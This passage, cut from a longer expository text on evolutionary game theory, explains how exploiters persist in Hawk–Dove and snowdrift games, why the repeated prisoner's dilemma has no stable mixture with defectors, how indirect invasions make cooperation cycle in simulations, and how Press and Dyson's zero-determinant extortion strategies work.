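|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (b − c)/2 (−3) | b (2) |
| **Dove** | 0 (0) | b/2 (1) |

If restraint counts as cooperation, a Hawk that meets a Dove exploits it. The Hawk gets 2, and the Dove gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get if it met another Dove.

Suppose Hawks make up a share h of the population and animals meet at random. Their average payoffs are:

Hawks: h(b − c)/2 + (1 − h)b

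Doves: (1 − h)b/2

The average payoff to Hawks exceeds that to Doves by (b − hc)/2, so Hawks become more common when h is below b/c and less common when it is above. With b = 2 and c = 8, the population is in balance at 25% Hawks. If Hawks fall to 10%, they average 1.5 to the Doves' 0.9 and increase, whereas at 40% they average 0 to the Doves' 0.6 and decline.

At the balance point, 37.5% of all meetings pair a Hawk with a Dove. Exploitation is then permanent in the population, rather than surging and disappearing as it does in the prisoner's dilemma.

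All this depends on the harm from injury, c, exceeding the value of the prize, b. With b = 8 and c = 2, two Hawks average 3 each from a fight, while a Dove gets nothing against a Hawk. Hawks then do better than Doves whatever their share of the population, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma with T = 8, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0.

### Why the mixture is stable

The definition of an ESS concerns a single resident strategy, so applying it here requires a mixed strategy. Let I play Hawk with probability p = b/c, and let a mutant J play Hawk with a different probability q. Hawk and Dove earn the same against I, so any mixture of them does too, and E(J,I) = E(I,I). John Haigh proved in his appendix to Maynard Smith's 1974 paper that every pure strategy an ESS uses must do equally well against it, so such ties are unavoidable.

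Everything therefore rests on the condition for ties, which asks whether I does better against J than J does against itself. Against a population that plays Hawk with probability q, playing Hawk beats playing Dove by (b − qc)/2. I plays Hawk more often than J by p − q, so

E(I,J) − E(J,J) = (p − q)(b − qc)/2 = c(p − q)²/2.

The squared term is positive for every q other than p, so the difference is also positive and the mixed strategy is an ESS. With b = 2 and c = 8, residents average −0.75 against a pure Hawk, while two pure Hawks average −3, so mutants that are too aggressive suffer from meeting each other. Residents average 1.25 against a pure Dove, while two Doves average 1, because mutants that are too timid leave prizes for the residents.

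### The snowdrift game

A similar balance arises when the cooperator produces something instead of holding back. In the snowdrift game, a drift blocks the road between two drivers, either of whom can shovel. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, let b be the benefit each driver gets from a clear road and c the total cost of clearing it. If both shovel, each gets b − c/2. If only one shovels, that driver gets b − c and the other gets b. If neither shovels, both get 0.

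If a share y of the population defects by staying in the car, cooperators average b − c/2 − yc/2 and defectors average (1 − y)b. Setting these equal and solving for y gives

y = c/(2b − c).

With b = 4 and c = 2, a third of the population defects at equilibrium, and everyone's average payoff is about 2.67. Defectors spread when they are rarer than that, because the other driver usually shovels, and decline when they are more common, because they too often meet each other and nobody shovels.

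But exploiters need not be a minority. In Sigmund's version of the game, shirkers make up 60% of the population. In general, defectors outnumber cooperators once the cost exceeds two thirds of the benefit. In the Hawk–Dove game, hawks outnumber doves once the prize is worth more than half the cost of an injury. If the cost of shovelling is more than the benefit b but less than 2b, a lone shoveller does worse than someone stuck in the snow, and Doebeli and Hauert note that the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

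Both equilibria are cases of the general rule for two strategies that each gain when rare. With the usual four payoffs, defectors settle at a share of

(T − R)/(T − R + S − P),

provided that T > R and S > P. As *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game* (2015) points out, a stable mixture exists if and only if both inequalities hold. The first makes exploiting cooperators profitable. The second makes cooperating with an exploiter better than joining it in defection.

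### Exploiters earn no more than their victims

The derivation equalises payoffs, so in the Hawk–Dove population with 25% Hawks, both types average 0.75. Three quarters of an animal's meetings are with Doves, and in these a Dove gets 1 and a Hawk gets 2. The rest are with Hawks, and in these a Dove gets nothing and a Hawk loses 3. Each Hawk profits at a Dove's expense whenever the two meet, but it loses the whole advantage in fights with other Hawks.

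This view predicts that exploiters are, on average, no more successful than anyone else. If they consistently did better, it would probably be because the population had not reached equilibrium, or because exploiters differed from their victims in something besides strategy, such as strength.

Everyone also does worse than in a population of Doves, where each would average 1. The same is true in any game with T > R > S > P. At equilibrium, a cooperator gets R from other cooperators but only S from defectors, so its average is below R. Defectors earn the same average, so they too would be better off if nobody exploited. Selection can't produce such a population, because the first Hawk among Doves earns 2.

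Removing Hawks would not help for long either, since the remaining Hawks would do better than the Doves and multiply. Changing the payoffs would have a lasting effect. If the loss from injury rises from 8 to 20, the equilibrium share of Hawks drops from 25% to 10%, and the average payoff rises from 0.75 to 0.9. Everyone, including the Hawks, is better off when fights are more dangerous, because fights become much rarer.

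### Fixed types or individuals who mix

At an equilibrium of 25% Hawks, a quarter of the animals might always play Hawk while the rest always play Dove, or every animal might play Hawk at random in a quarter of its contests. Maynard Smith allowed for both, and the mathematics often does not distinguish them, because each strategy's expected payoff depends only on how often opponents play Hawk overall. Once that rate is 25%, pure Hawks, pure Doves and individuals who mix the two in any proportion all earn an average of 0.75.

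A claim about exploiters, however, depends on whether animals have fixed types or all mix the two strategies. If types are fixed, a Hawk exploits its opponent in three quarters of its contests and is never exploited, while a Dove is exploited in a quarter of its contests and never exploits its opponent. If everyone mixes, each animal exploits its opponent in 3/16 of its contests and is exploited in another 3/16, so exploitation is still common but no separate class of animals is responsible for it.

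Watching one contest per animal can't distinguish the two populations, because 25% of moves are Hawk in both. An observer has to follow the same individuals through several contests. If some attack nearly every time and others almost never, that suggests lasting differences between individuals. Even then, the differences might come from size, age or hunger instead of an inherited strategy, so a count of aggressive acts is weak evidence for a stable minority of exploiters.

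### What other strategies do to the mixture

The Hawk–Dove mixture is an ESS against mutants that differ only in how often they fight. Whether it is stable against strategies that use more information must be checked separately. Doebeli and Hauert discuss Retaliator, which displays until its opponent attacks and then fights back. With b = 2 and c = 8, Retaliator gets 1 against Doves and −3 against Hawks. Its average in the equilibrium population is 0, below the residents' 0.75, so it can't invade. But Hawks can't invade a population that already consists of Retaliators, so the mixture is only one of two possible outcomes.

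Bourgeois is more of a threat. It plays Hawk when it holds the territory and Dove when it does not. If each animal is the holder half the time, Bourgeois plays Hawk in half its contests and earns the same 0.75 against the mixture as the residents do. But two Bourgeois players never fight each other, because only one of them is the holder, so they average 1 each. The residents average only 0.25 against Bourgeois, so Bourgeois spreads. The mixture is stable only where animals can't tell who arrived first, or don't act on it.

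The share of cooperators also depends on who meets whom. Clustering protects cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma. In the snowdrift game, however, Doebeli and Hauert report that cooperators are usually rarer when players interact only with their neighbours on a grid than when they are paired at random, even though cooperation is easier to sustain in this game. The exception is when cooperation costs little compared with its benefit. Players do best by doing the opposite of their neighbours, so cooperators form thin branching filaments instead of compact clusters and are exposed to defectors along most of each filament.

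Reciprocity is effective against exploiters in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it need not eliminate them in the repeated snowdrift game. Ramazi and Cao (2019), in *Global Convergence for Replicator Dynamics of Repeated Snowdrift Games*, studied a population of ALLC, ALLD, TFT and a suspicious version of TFT that defects in the first round. They proved that the mixture of ALLC and ALLD is stable for all payoffs with T > R > S > P, so the population returns to it after any small disturbance, including the arrival of a few reciprocators.

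The snowdrift payoffs used above (T = 4, R = 3, S = 2 and P = 0) show why. Over ten rounds, the residents average about 26.7 at the equilibrium with one third ALLD, while a TFT player averages about 20.7. The TFT player gets 30 from an ALLC player but only 2 from an ALLD player, since it shovels in the first round and refuses for the other nine. An ALLC player gets 20 from the same defector, because being exploited yields more than mutual defection. Reciprocators can still do well if enough of them are present at the start, and for some payoffs and starting points Ramazi and Cao's populations end up in full cooperation.

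### Why the repeated prisoner's dilemma has no such mixture

The prisoner's dilemma reverses the order of S and P, which rules out any mixed ESS that contains ALLD, no matter how long the games last or which other strategies are available.

To see why, suppose that I is such an ESS and uses ALLD some of the time. Every strategy in the mixture must do equally well against I, so E(ALLD,I) = E(I,I). A mutant that plays only ALLD therefore does as well against I as the residents do, and I can be an ESS only if E(I,ALLD) > E(ALLD,ALLD). But a player facing ALLD gets P in each round it defects and the smaller payoff S in each round it cooperates. With δ = 0.9, its expected total is at most 10, which is what ALLD gets against itself. The condition fails, so I is not an ESS.

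Hawks do worse against a Hawk than any other strategy does, which limits their numbers, but ALLD does at least as well against ALLD as any other strategy does.

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, proved this result for a game in which relationships can start afresh. Each player commits to a sequence of moves and repeats the last one forever. Two partners continue through their sequences as long as they make the same move. When their moves differ, they receive the payoffs for that round and both go back to the beginning. Players can sustain cooperation without remembering who did what, because anyone who exploits a partner has to go through the opening moves again.

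With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a weight of 0.9 on each further round, two players who defect once and then cooperate earn 28 each. A player who defects in every round against such a partner gets alternating payoffs of 1 and 5, worth about 28.9, so a single opening defection is too short to deter exploitation. Two players who defect twice before cooperating earn 26.2 each, while a constant defector facing such a partner gets only about 22. Russell and colleagues call the opening run of defections a "hazing period". It wastes some of the gains from cooperation but makes starting again less rewarding.

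When sequences are three moves long, the only stable ones at these values are constant defection and two defections followed by cooperation. If constant defectors outnumber the others by more than about 1.42 to 1, the whole population ends up defecting constantly. Below that ratio, it ends up playing the cooperative sequence. At the exact ratio, with about 59% constant defectors, the two types earn the same and could coexist, but any slight disturbance moves the population towards one sequence or the other.

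Longer sequences allow many more cooperative outcomes. With seven moves and players who value the future almost as much as the present, 16 cooperative sequences are stable, as is constant defection. In simulations, populations most often reached cooperative sequences with longer hazing periods than necessary. Yet in all of these outcomes, partners make the same move as each other in every round, so neither exploits the other.

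### A mixture can last without being an ESS

A mixture that fails the ESS test can still be stable under the replicator equation if it contains three or more strategies. Taylor and Jonker (1978) note in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* that the ESS conditions and stability under the replicator equation coincide when there are only two strategies. ALLD therefore can't form a stable mixture with just one other strategy.

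Taylor and Jonker's example has these payoffs to the player choosing the row:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategy 1** | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| **Strategy 2** | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| **Strategy 3** | 1 | 4 | 3 |

When the three strategies have shares of 15/35, 11/35 and 9/35, each earns an average payoff of 86/35, or about 2.46. A small group of mutants could then enter, playing only strategies 1 and 2 in the ratio 18 to 17. The group as a whole earns the same as the residents against the original population, but slightly more than the residents against the mutants (about 2.26 versus 2.24), so the original mixture is not an ESS.

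The outcome depends on whether individuals mix strategies. If every mutant chooses at random between strategies 1 and 2 in that ratio, and the residents mix in theirs, the mutants spread. If the group instead consists of fixed types, strategy 2 averages about 3.06 against it and strategy 1 only 1.51. Strategy 2 therefore grows faster, the ratio shifts away from 18 to 17, and the population spirals back to where it started. So a mixture of fixed types can persist even though mutants would spread among individuals who mix in the same proportions.

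This leaves open the possibility that ALLD survives in a repeated prisoner's dilemma as one of three or more types. Grujić, Cuesta and Sánchez (2012) found something close to this in *On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators*, using strategies taken from experiments with people. Unlike TFT players, their conditional cooperators take account of their own last move as well as those of others. Under the replicator equation, steady defectors, steady cooperators and conditional cooperators could coexist in groups of up to four. The range of starting populations that led to coexistence shrank as groups grew, and they could not find a point of coexistence for groups of five. They proved that none exists in the limit of very large groups.

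Coexistence of this kind depends on the particular conditional strategy and on group size, and it lacks the simple self-correction of the Hawk–Dove game. The argument that exploiters last because they do badly when they mostly meet each other holds only if S > P, meaning that a cooperator facing a defector does better than a defector facing another defector. The same requirement also applies in larger groups. *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* (2024) reports that in snowdrift games with any number of players, a population of defectors is unstable as long as the two-player version is also a snowdrift game.

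Whether a real case meets the requirement depends more on what happens to the victim than on how much the exploiter gains. Doebeli and Hauert give the example of yeast cells that secrete an enzyme to release food. Other cells take much of the food without making any enzyme, but a producer surrounded by them may still be better off than if it stopped producing and starved with the rest.

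## The view that nothing is stable and exploitation keeps returning

A population playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma should settle into either reciprocity or defection, because the game has no self-correcting mixture like that of Hawks and Doves. Neither state is secure, because some mutants behave exactly like the residents as long as they meet only residents, so selection doesn't remove them. If these mutants become common by chance, they can allow a third strategy to spread that the residents would have kept out. On this view, exploitation persists because cooperation keeps collapsing and recovering, and each recovery gives defectors new cooperators to exploit.

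### Why no pure strategy is an ESS

A pure strategy prescribes one definite move after every possible history of the game. When two players use the same pure strategy, their moves follow a single fixed path, and they never use most of what the strategy prescribes. Two tit-for-tat (TFT) players, for example, never have to retaliate.

A mutant that differs from the residents only in one of these unused responses earns the same as they do, both against them and against its own kind. The residents therefore fail the ESS condition for ties, as Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein pointed out in 1984. One could reply that TFT is still neutrally stable, since the mutant only ties with it. In *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) make an argument that is harder to dismiss, because a third strategy breaks the tie against the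 residents.

Their example adds two relatives of TFT. Suspicious tit-for-tat (STFT) defects in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Tit-for-two-tats (TF2T) cooperates until its partner has defected twice in a row, so it forgives a single defection. With δ = 0.9, the expected totals for the player choosing the row are:

| | Against TFT | Against TF2T | Against STFT |
|---|---|---|---|
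| **TFT** | 30 | 30 | 23.7 |
| **TF2T** | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| **STFT** | 26.3 | 32 | 10 |

When TFT meets STFT, each copies the other's last move, so they take turns defecting. TFT gets 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, which adds up to about 23.7. TF2T ignores STFT's opening defection and cooperates again in the second round. STFT copies TF2T's first-round cooperation, so both cooperate from then on. TF2T gets 0 in the first round and 3 in each of the 9 further rounds expected, for a total of 27.

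Tit for Tat (TFT) and Tit for Two Tats (TF2T) earn the same except against Suspicious Tit for Tat (STFT), where TF2T earns more. TF2T therefore does better in any population that contains some STFT players. But selection works against STFT among TFT players, so it persists only if mutation keeps reintroducing it. TF2T's advantage is also small, about 0.03 points out of 30 if 1% of the population plays STFT.

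The same trick works against any pure strategy, I. Let a rare strategy K open with the move that I doesn't open with, and then defect in the second round. Because I is pure, its second move against K is fixed. Let J be a mutant that behaves exactly like I unless its partner opens as K does, in which case J makes the other second move and defects from the third round on. From the third round on, K cooperates forever if its partner made J's second move, and otherwise defects forever.

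I and J never see K's opening when they play each other, so they tie. Against K, J gets 5 in every round from the third on, while I gets at most 1. In the second round, J can lose at most 1 point relative to I, which happens when J cooperates and I would have defected. With the payoffs used here, J therefore comes out ahead whenever δ exceeds 1/5. K is highly contrived, but TF2T and STFT show that simpler strategies can have the same effect. The proof also applies to unconditional defection (ALLD), which is a pure strategy like TFT.

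In this example, TF2T players also become victims if they replace TFT. A rare STFT player earns 32 to their 30 by exploiting their forgiveness once per relationship. STFT spreads until it makes up 2/19 of the population (about 11%), where both types average 29.7. These mild exploiters persist as a minority, and TFT can't break up the mixture because it averages only 29.3 there. But a player that defects every other round spreads, averaging almost 39, because TF2T retaliates only after two consecutive defections.

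### How much stability is left

Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak replied in *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation* (1995) that weaker kinds of stability are still possible and favour cooperation. According to *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, they showed that infinitely many strategies are neutrally stable. They also found that strategies that begin by cooperating and retaliate against defection need the smallest share of the population to persist, whatever the others play.

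Mutants who recognise each other are dangerous opponents for TFT. Suppose δ = 0.9 and the mutants open with a defection, then cooperate with anyone who opened the same way and defect against everybody else. They earn 28 against each other and 14 against TFT players, who earn 9 against them and 30 against each other. TFT does better as long as it makes up more than 19/35 of the population, or about 54%, and this threshold falls towards one half as games get longer. ALLD needs about 94% of the population to resist TFT, because TFT does better once its share exceeds 1/17.

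This doesn't contradict Boyd and Lorberbaum. In their example, tit for two tats (TF2T) grows faster than tit for tat (TFT), but both do better than suspicious tit for tat (STFT). While STFT is rare and TF2T makes up less than about 41% of the population, TFT gains more from the decline of STFT than it loses to TF2T, so its share still grows. But if new STFT players keep arriving, each wave shifts the population a little further towards TF2T, the more forgiving strategy.

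### Mistakes restore stability, for defectors too

All these ties depend on players making no mistakes. If players sometimes defect or cooperate by accident, every sequence of moves occurs occasionally, so responses that would otherwise never be used affect payoffs. In *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989), Boyd showed that a pure strategy can be an ESS when mistakes are always possible, provided it is the best response to itself after every sequence of moves.

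ALLD passes this test because, whatever has happened before, a player who cooperates with an unconditional defector gets 0 instead of 1 and gains nothing later. Ordinary TFT fails because, if a TFT player's partner has just defected by accident, retaliating starts a feud worth about 26.3, while forgiving is worth 30.

Boyd found that a modified version of TFT does pass. A player who has defected by mistake accepts one retaliatory defection and keeps cooperating, which ends the dispute. At δ = 0.9, if no further mistakes occur, accepting the punishment is worth 27, while defecting once more and accepting it a round later is worth 25.3. Deliberately defecting on a cooperative partner and then making amends is worth 29.3, compared with 30 for steady cooperation.

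Lorberbaum and colleagues (2002) suggested in *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* that the missing ESS might be a technicality that depends on implausibly perfect players. They required every strategy to cooperate with a probability of at least e and at most 1 − e after any history. When e is small enough, exactly three memory-one strategies are evolutionarily stable: win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS); ALLD; and Grudge, which cooperates after mutual cooperation and otherwise defects.

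Only WSLS keeps a population cooperating. If two Grudge players each make mistakes 1% of the time, a run of mutual cooperation lasts about 50 rounds before one of them defects by accident. Another run starts only when both cooperate by accident in the same round, which happens once in 10,000 rounds. Grudge players therefore cooperate with each other only about 0.5% of the time.

WSLS also needs favourable payoffs, and with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 it is not evolutionarily stable. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (2022) states the condition as a high enough ratio of benefit to cost and rare enough errors. Errors help cooperation less when players take turns than when they move at the same time. In the turn-taking game, every memory-one strategy that sustains cooperation in equilibrium has to randomise after mutual defection, and none is evolutionarily stable.

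Mistakes thus make stability possible again, but the stable population may be one of cooperators or of defectors. The protection against invasion can also be weak when mistakes are rare. If two strategies behave differently only after a mistake, the difference in their payoffs shrinks as mistakes become rarer, and in a finite population chance can override a small difference.

### An indirect invasion, step by step

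In a population playing tit-for-tat (TFT), unconditional cooperators (ALLC) earn the same payoff of 30 as the residents, so their numbers rise and fall at random. This drift can undo cooperation even when defectors have no direct advantage.

If ALLC reaches a share y of the population, a rare defector meets an ALLC player with probability y and earns

14(1 − y) + 50y = 14 + 36y.

This exceeds the residents' 30 once y is above 4/9, and ALLD can then spread. In *Evolution of Strategies in Repeated Games with Discounting*, van Veelen investigated such sequences, called indirect invasions, in which a neutral mutant gives a second mutant its advantage.

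While defectors are absent, the descendants of one ALLC mutant have a 9/(4N) chance of ever drifting to 4/9 of a population of size N. That is about 1 in 44 for a population of 100 and 1 in 444 for a population of 1,000.

Passing 4/9 also doesn't guarantee that defection wins. As defectors multiply, they ruin ALLC players faster than TFT players, and they may run out of easy victims while plenty of TFT players remain. Let x, y and z be the shares of TFT, ALLC and ALLD. Under the replicator equation, defectors take over if

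z > 16x − 2y,

and otherwise they eventually die out. For a small group of defectors, the condition comes down to an ALLC share above 8/9. If ALLC starts at two thirds of the population and TFT at one third, defectors climb to about 40% and then vanish, leaving TFT at 84% and ALLC at 16%. Such an outbreak of exploitation makes the population safer, because it removes the ALLC players who made it possible. Drift then has to start over.

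Populations of defectors can be invaded in the same way. STFT always defects against ALLD and against itself, so it earns the same 10 as the residents and its share can grow by drift. But it answers cooperation with cooperation. *No Strategy Can Win* describes a second mutant that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner. This mutant earns 8.1 against ALLD and 27 against STFT, so at δ = 0.9 it can spread once STFT makes up about 10% of the population. TFT can spread when STFT makes up only about 7%, although TFT and STFT then take turns defecting instead of cooperating steadily.

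### Every equilibrium has an exit

These paths out of TFT and ALLD are examples of a general result. In *In and out of equilibrium I*, García and van Veelen (2016) proved that if δ is high enough, every equilibrium of the repeated game can be invaded by some neutral mutant that drifts in and gives a second mutant an advantage. The result covers finite mixtures of strategies as well as single ones, and applies to any game with a conflict between individual and collective interests.

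Mutants can destabilise a population in two ways. If residents cooperate at least some of the time, they must be ready to punish anyone who defects instead, because otherwise defectors would already have spread. A mutant can lose this readiness without any visible change in behaviour, and defectors can then exploit the mutant. If residents cooperate less than they could, a mutant can behave as they do but be willing to respond to an offer of cooperation, and a second mutant can make the offer. More memory or intelligence doesn't prevent this, since a cleverer strategy also has unused responses.

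One objection is that an animal or a person may use up resources remembering how to punish, even when there is no one to punish. Van Veelen and García (2012), in *In and out of equilibrium II*, modelled players as finite automata. Each automaton has a list of internal states, and each state specifies a move and a rule for which state comes next. The model subtracts a small amount from a player's payoff for every state. TFT needs two states, while ALLD and ALLC need only one, so ALLC does slightly better than TFT among TFT players instead of tying with them.

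With such penalties on states, ALLD becomes the only ESS, and it has a positive invasion barrier that holds against every mutant. A strategy that sustains some cooperation can still be neutrally stable, but only if it begins with at least one defection. These opening defections, which resemble the hazing periods of Russell and colleagues, use the punishing states, so a mutant can't raise its payoff by dropping those states. Populations can still move away from these strategies, because a mutant that keeps all its states but stops reacting to defection incurs no extra penalty.

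In van Veelen and García's simulations, populations with low fees still moved through a range of cooperation levels and escaped from ALLD. When the fee is tiny, ALLD is an ESS with a very low invasion barrier, which gives it little protection in a finite population. A mutant that pays the fee is at so small a disadvantage that it can spread by chance almost as easily as a neutral one.

### Cycles in simulated populations

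García and van Veelen tested the theory with automata that could have any number of states. Individuals met in random pairs, left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and occasionally mutated. A mutation added or deleted a state, changed a state's move, or changed a rule for moving between states. *No Strategy Can Win* describes runs in which populations of 512 and 1,024 swung between cooperation and defection, with a mutation probability of 1 in 10,000 and δ at 0.75.

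To find out what caused the swings, they tracked which strategies made up at least 90% of the population and checked whether each change began with a neutral mutant. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the exits from equilibrium in populations above 500, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000. Larger populations also spent nearly all their time in equilibrium. The theory predicts both results, because selection quickly brings a large population to some equilibrium but doesn't block the indirect invasions that move it away again.

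Short simulations can miss the return of exploitation. In 1993 David Fogel evolved automata for at most 1,000 generations and saw cooperation emerge from defection, but his runs were too short to show whether it would last. In Kristian Lindgren's simulations two years earlier, which ran for up to 90,000 generations, cooperation repeatedly collapsed.

How often a cycling population cooperates depends on how long its cooperative and defecting periods last, as Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak note in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (2018). In work with automata, van Veelen, García, Rand and Nowak found endless oscillations in which defection was substantially more frequent than cooperation (*Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, 2012).

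The thresholds calculated above would suggest the opposite, since STFT needs to reach only 7% to 10% before a population can move away from defection, while ALLC needs to reach 44% before one can move away from TFT. Mutation probably explains part of the difference. Changing a single rule turns the TFT automaton into ALLC, but turning one-state ALLD into STFT takes at least two changes, because the automaton needs a second state and a rule that leads to it. Cooperation may therefore break down more often because mutation more easily produces the strategies that undermine it.

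Population structure changed the outcome. The same paper reports high levels of cooperation based on conditional strategies when individuals meet their own type somewhat more often than by chance, a pattern called assortment.

Weak assortment is enough for TFT to invade a population of defectors without waiting for STFT, because clustered TFT players only need to play more than 1 in 21 of their games with each other. Assortment does less to prevent defection from returning. If 10% of meetings are certain to be with a player's own type and the rest are random, ALLC has to reach about 51% of a TFT population before ALLD can spread, compared with 44% under random pairing.

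### Large populations with frequent mutation

The strongest evidence that cooperation can dominate without assortment comes from simulations by Nowak, a co-author of the 2012 paper. In these simulations, from August 2026, populations cooperated nearly all the time. Nowak doesn't dispute the cycles, and he writes that cooperation is never fully stable. His result concerns how long each phase lasts.

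In each generation of his model, every player picks one random partner for an endlessly repeated game. Players then revise their strategies. With probability μ, a player adopts a random new strategy. Otherwise it compares its payoff, π_F, with that of a random role model, π_R, and copies the role model with probability

1/(1 + exp[−β(π_R − π_F)/2]).

The parameter β is the strength of selection. When β is zero, players copy at random, and when it is high, they nearly always copy a more successful role model and ignore a less successful one. A memory-one strategy has four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round. In a new strategy, each probability is equally likely to be almost 0, almost 1, or anywhere between. "Almost" means within 1 in 10,000, so every player makes occasional mistakes.

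Nowak studied donation games in which cooperating cost 95% of the benefit it gave, with populations of 100, 500 and 1,000 and mutation rates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With 1,000 players and β = 100, the population cooperated more than 90% of the time at mutation rates between about 0.03% and 4%. Above that range, cooperation breaks down because mutants arrive faster than selection can act on them.

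The lengths of the phases explain this. At β = 10 and very low mutation rates, a period of defection lasted about 80,000 generations in a population of 1,000 and about 270,000 in a population of 100. When mutation rose to about 0.5%, it lasted only a few hundred, because clusters of TFT-like mutants formed quickly. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, had already found that mutation helps cooperation in populations of 100 to 200. In their donation games, intermediate mutation rates produced high levels of cooperation even when the benefit was slightly greater than the cost. With one round of memory, high cooperation ordinarily requires a benefit at least twice the cost.

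Mutation shortens periods of defection in both small and large populations, but its effect on periods of cooperation depends on population size. With 100 players, more mutation always made cooperation end sooner. With 1,000 players, cooperative periods were longest at a mutation rate of about 0.03%, when they lasted around 50,000 generations, roughly 2.5 times as long as with very rare mutation. Nowak argues that cooperation usually ends when reciprocators drift towards leniency, and that mutation in a large population can slow this drift by maintaining a diverse community of strategies.

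The simple case of TFT and ALLC suggests how diversity could protect a population from exploitation. Suppose mutation keeps 1% of a population playing ALLD. TFT earns 9 more points than ALLC from each defector it meets, so its average is higher by 0.09 points out of 30, or 0.3%, and ALLC is no longer neutral. As a rule of thumb, selection outweighs chance when a relative advantage is larger than 1/N. An advantage of 0.3% is large enough in a population of 1,000 but not in one of 100, where ALLC drifts almost as freely as if there were no defectors. A few unsuccessful defectors, constantly reintroduced by mutation, can thus protect a large population from a much bigger outbreak of defection.

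Population size matters more when the cost of cooperation is high. At a cost of 99% of the benefit, cooperation failed completely in populations below about 2,500, while players in a population of 100,000 cooperated about 91% of the time. Stronger selection doesn't always increase cooperation. With 100 players and β = 10,000, the population cooperated at most about 15% of the time, because selection eliminated lone reciprocators before enough of them could accumulate.

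### What separates the two results

The simulations with automata and Nowak's simulations differ in several ways at once:

| | *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* | Nowak |
|---|---|---|
| **Population** | 512 and 1,024 in the runs shown | 100 to 100,000 |
| **Mutation** | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 1 in 100 as the standard |
| **Strategies allowed** | automata with any number of states | one or two rounds of memory |
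| **New strategies** | the old one with a small change | drawn afresh, often close to 0 or 1 |
| **Mistakes** | none | at least 1 in 10,000 moves |

Population size alone can't explain the disagreement, since both studies include populations of about 1,000. The mutation rate is a more obvious candidate. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a population of 1,000 gets only one mutant every ten generations on average. Nowak's populations of that size also defected more than they cooperated when the mutation rate was below 1 in 10,000.

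The kind of mutation also matters. Nowak got poorer results when probabilities were drawn evenly, and he cites García and Traulsen's *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2012), which found less cooperation when mutants could differ from their parents only in limited ways. García and van Veelen's automata change by small steps, while Nowak's players can jump from ALLD to near-perfect TFT at once. The automata also include an unlimited number of strategies that behave identically until something unexpected happens. In Nowak's model, mistakes reveal some of the differences between strategies.

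Which conditions are more realistic depends on how behaviour spreads. One random change per hundred births would be a very high rate for a single genetic trait. People who learn from each other may well experiment that often, although they seldom pick strategies at random. Nowak's conditions therefore seem closer to cultural change than to genetic evolution, and neither model shows how a real population generates new strategies.

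Exploitation is episodic in both sets of results, because it can be widespread only while a population is moving between cooperation and defection. In Nowak's simulations, these intermediate periods lasted between tens and a few hundred generations over most of the range of mutation rates, compared with tens of thousands for the longest cooperative periods. Indirect invasions can explain why exploitation returns after disappearing, but they can't easily explain how the same kind of player could profit at others' expense generation after generation, since either the victims run out or the reciprocators recover.

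## The view that extortion can hold partners to unequal terms

A defector loses its victims because cooperating with it earns less than defecting. An exploiter that left its partner a small profit from cooperating might keep the same partner indefinitely. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that this is possible in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because one player can force a fixed linear relation between the two average scores, whatever the other player does. For example, it can ensure that it gains three points above the mutual-defection payoff for every point its partner gains above that payoff. Theorists had generally assumed that no simple strategy could enforce such unfair terms.

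### How one player can tie the scores together

Suppose two players repeat a game forever. Let v₁ be the share of rounds in which both cooperate, v₂ the share in which only the first cooperates, v₃ the share in which only the second does, and v₄ the share in which both defect. The first player uses a memory-one strategy, cooperating with probabilities p₁ to p₄ after these four outcomes, respectively.

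Press and Dyson start from the fact that, in the long run, one more round leaves the four shares unchanged. This gives a set of linear equations. Cramer's rule, a textbook method, solves such equations with determinants, which are numbers calculated from square tables. With it, Press and Dyson write the long-run average of any list of four payoffs, apart from a scaling factor, as the determinant of a four-by-four table. One column of the table is the list of payoffs. Another depends only on the first player's strategy:

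p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃, p₄.

A determinant is zero whenever one column is a multiple of another. The first player can therefore pick some combination of the two players' payoffs and set its four probabilities so that its own column is a multiple of that combination. The long-run average of the combination is then zero whatever the partner does, because the partner's choices affect a different column. Press and Dyson called these zero-determinant strategies.

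Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a proof that needs no determinants. The four entries in the first player's column are the changes in its chance of cooperating from one round to the next. If it has just cooperated, that chance goes from 1 to p₁ or p₂, and if it has just defected, from 0 to p₃ or p₄. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because a probability can't keep rising or falling forever. So

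(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0,

whatever the partner does.

An extortioner uses this to enforce

s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P),

where s_X is its own average score, s_Y is its partner's, and χ is the extortion factor, which is greater than 1. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities that do this are

p₁ = 1 − 2φ(χ − 1), p₂ = 1 − φ(4χ + 1), p₃ = φ(χ + 4), p₄ = 0.

Here φ can be any positive number up to 1/(4χ + 1). It affects how quickly the players move between outcomes but not the relation between their scores. Press and Dyson's example has χ = 3 and φ = 1/26:

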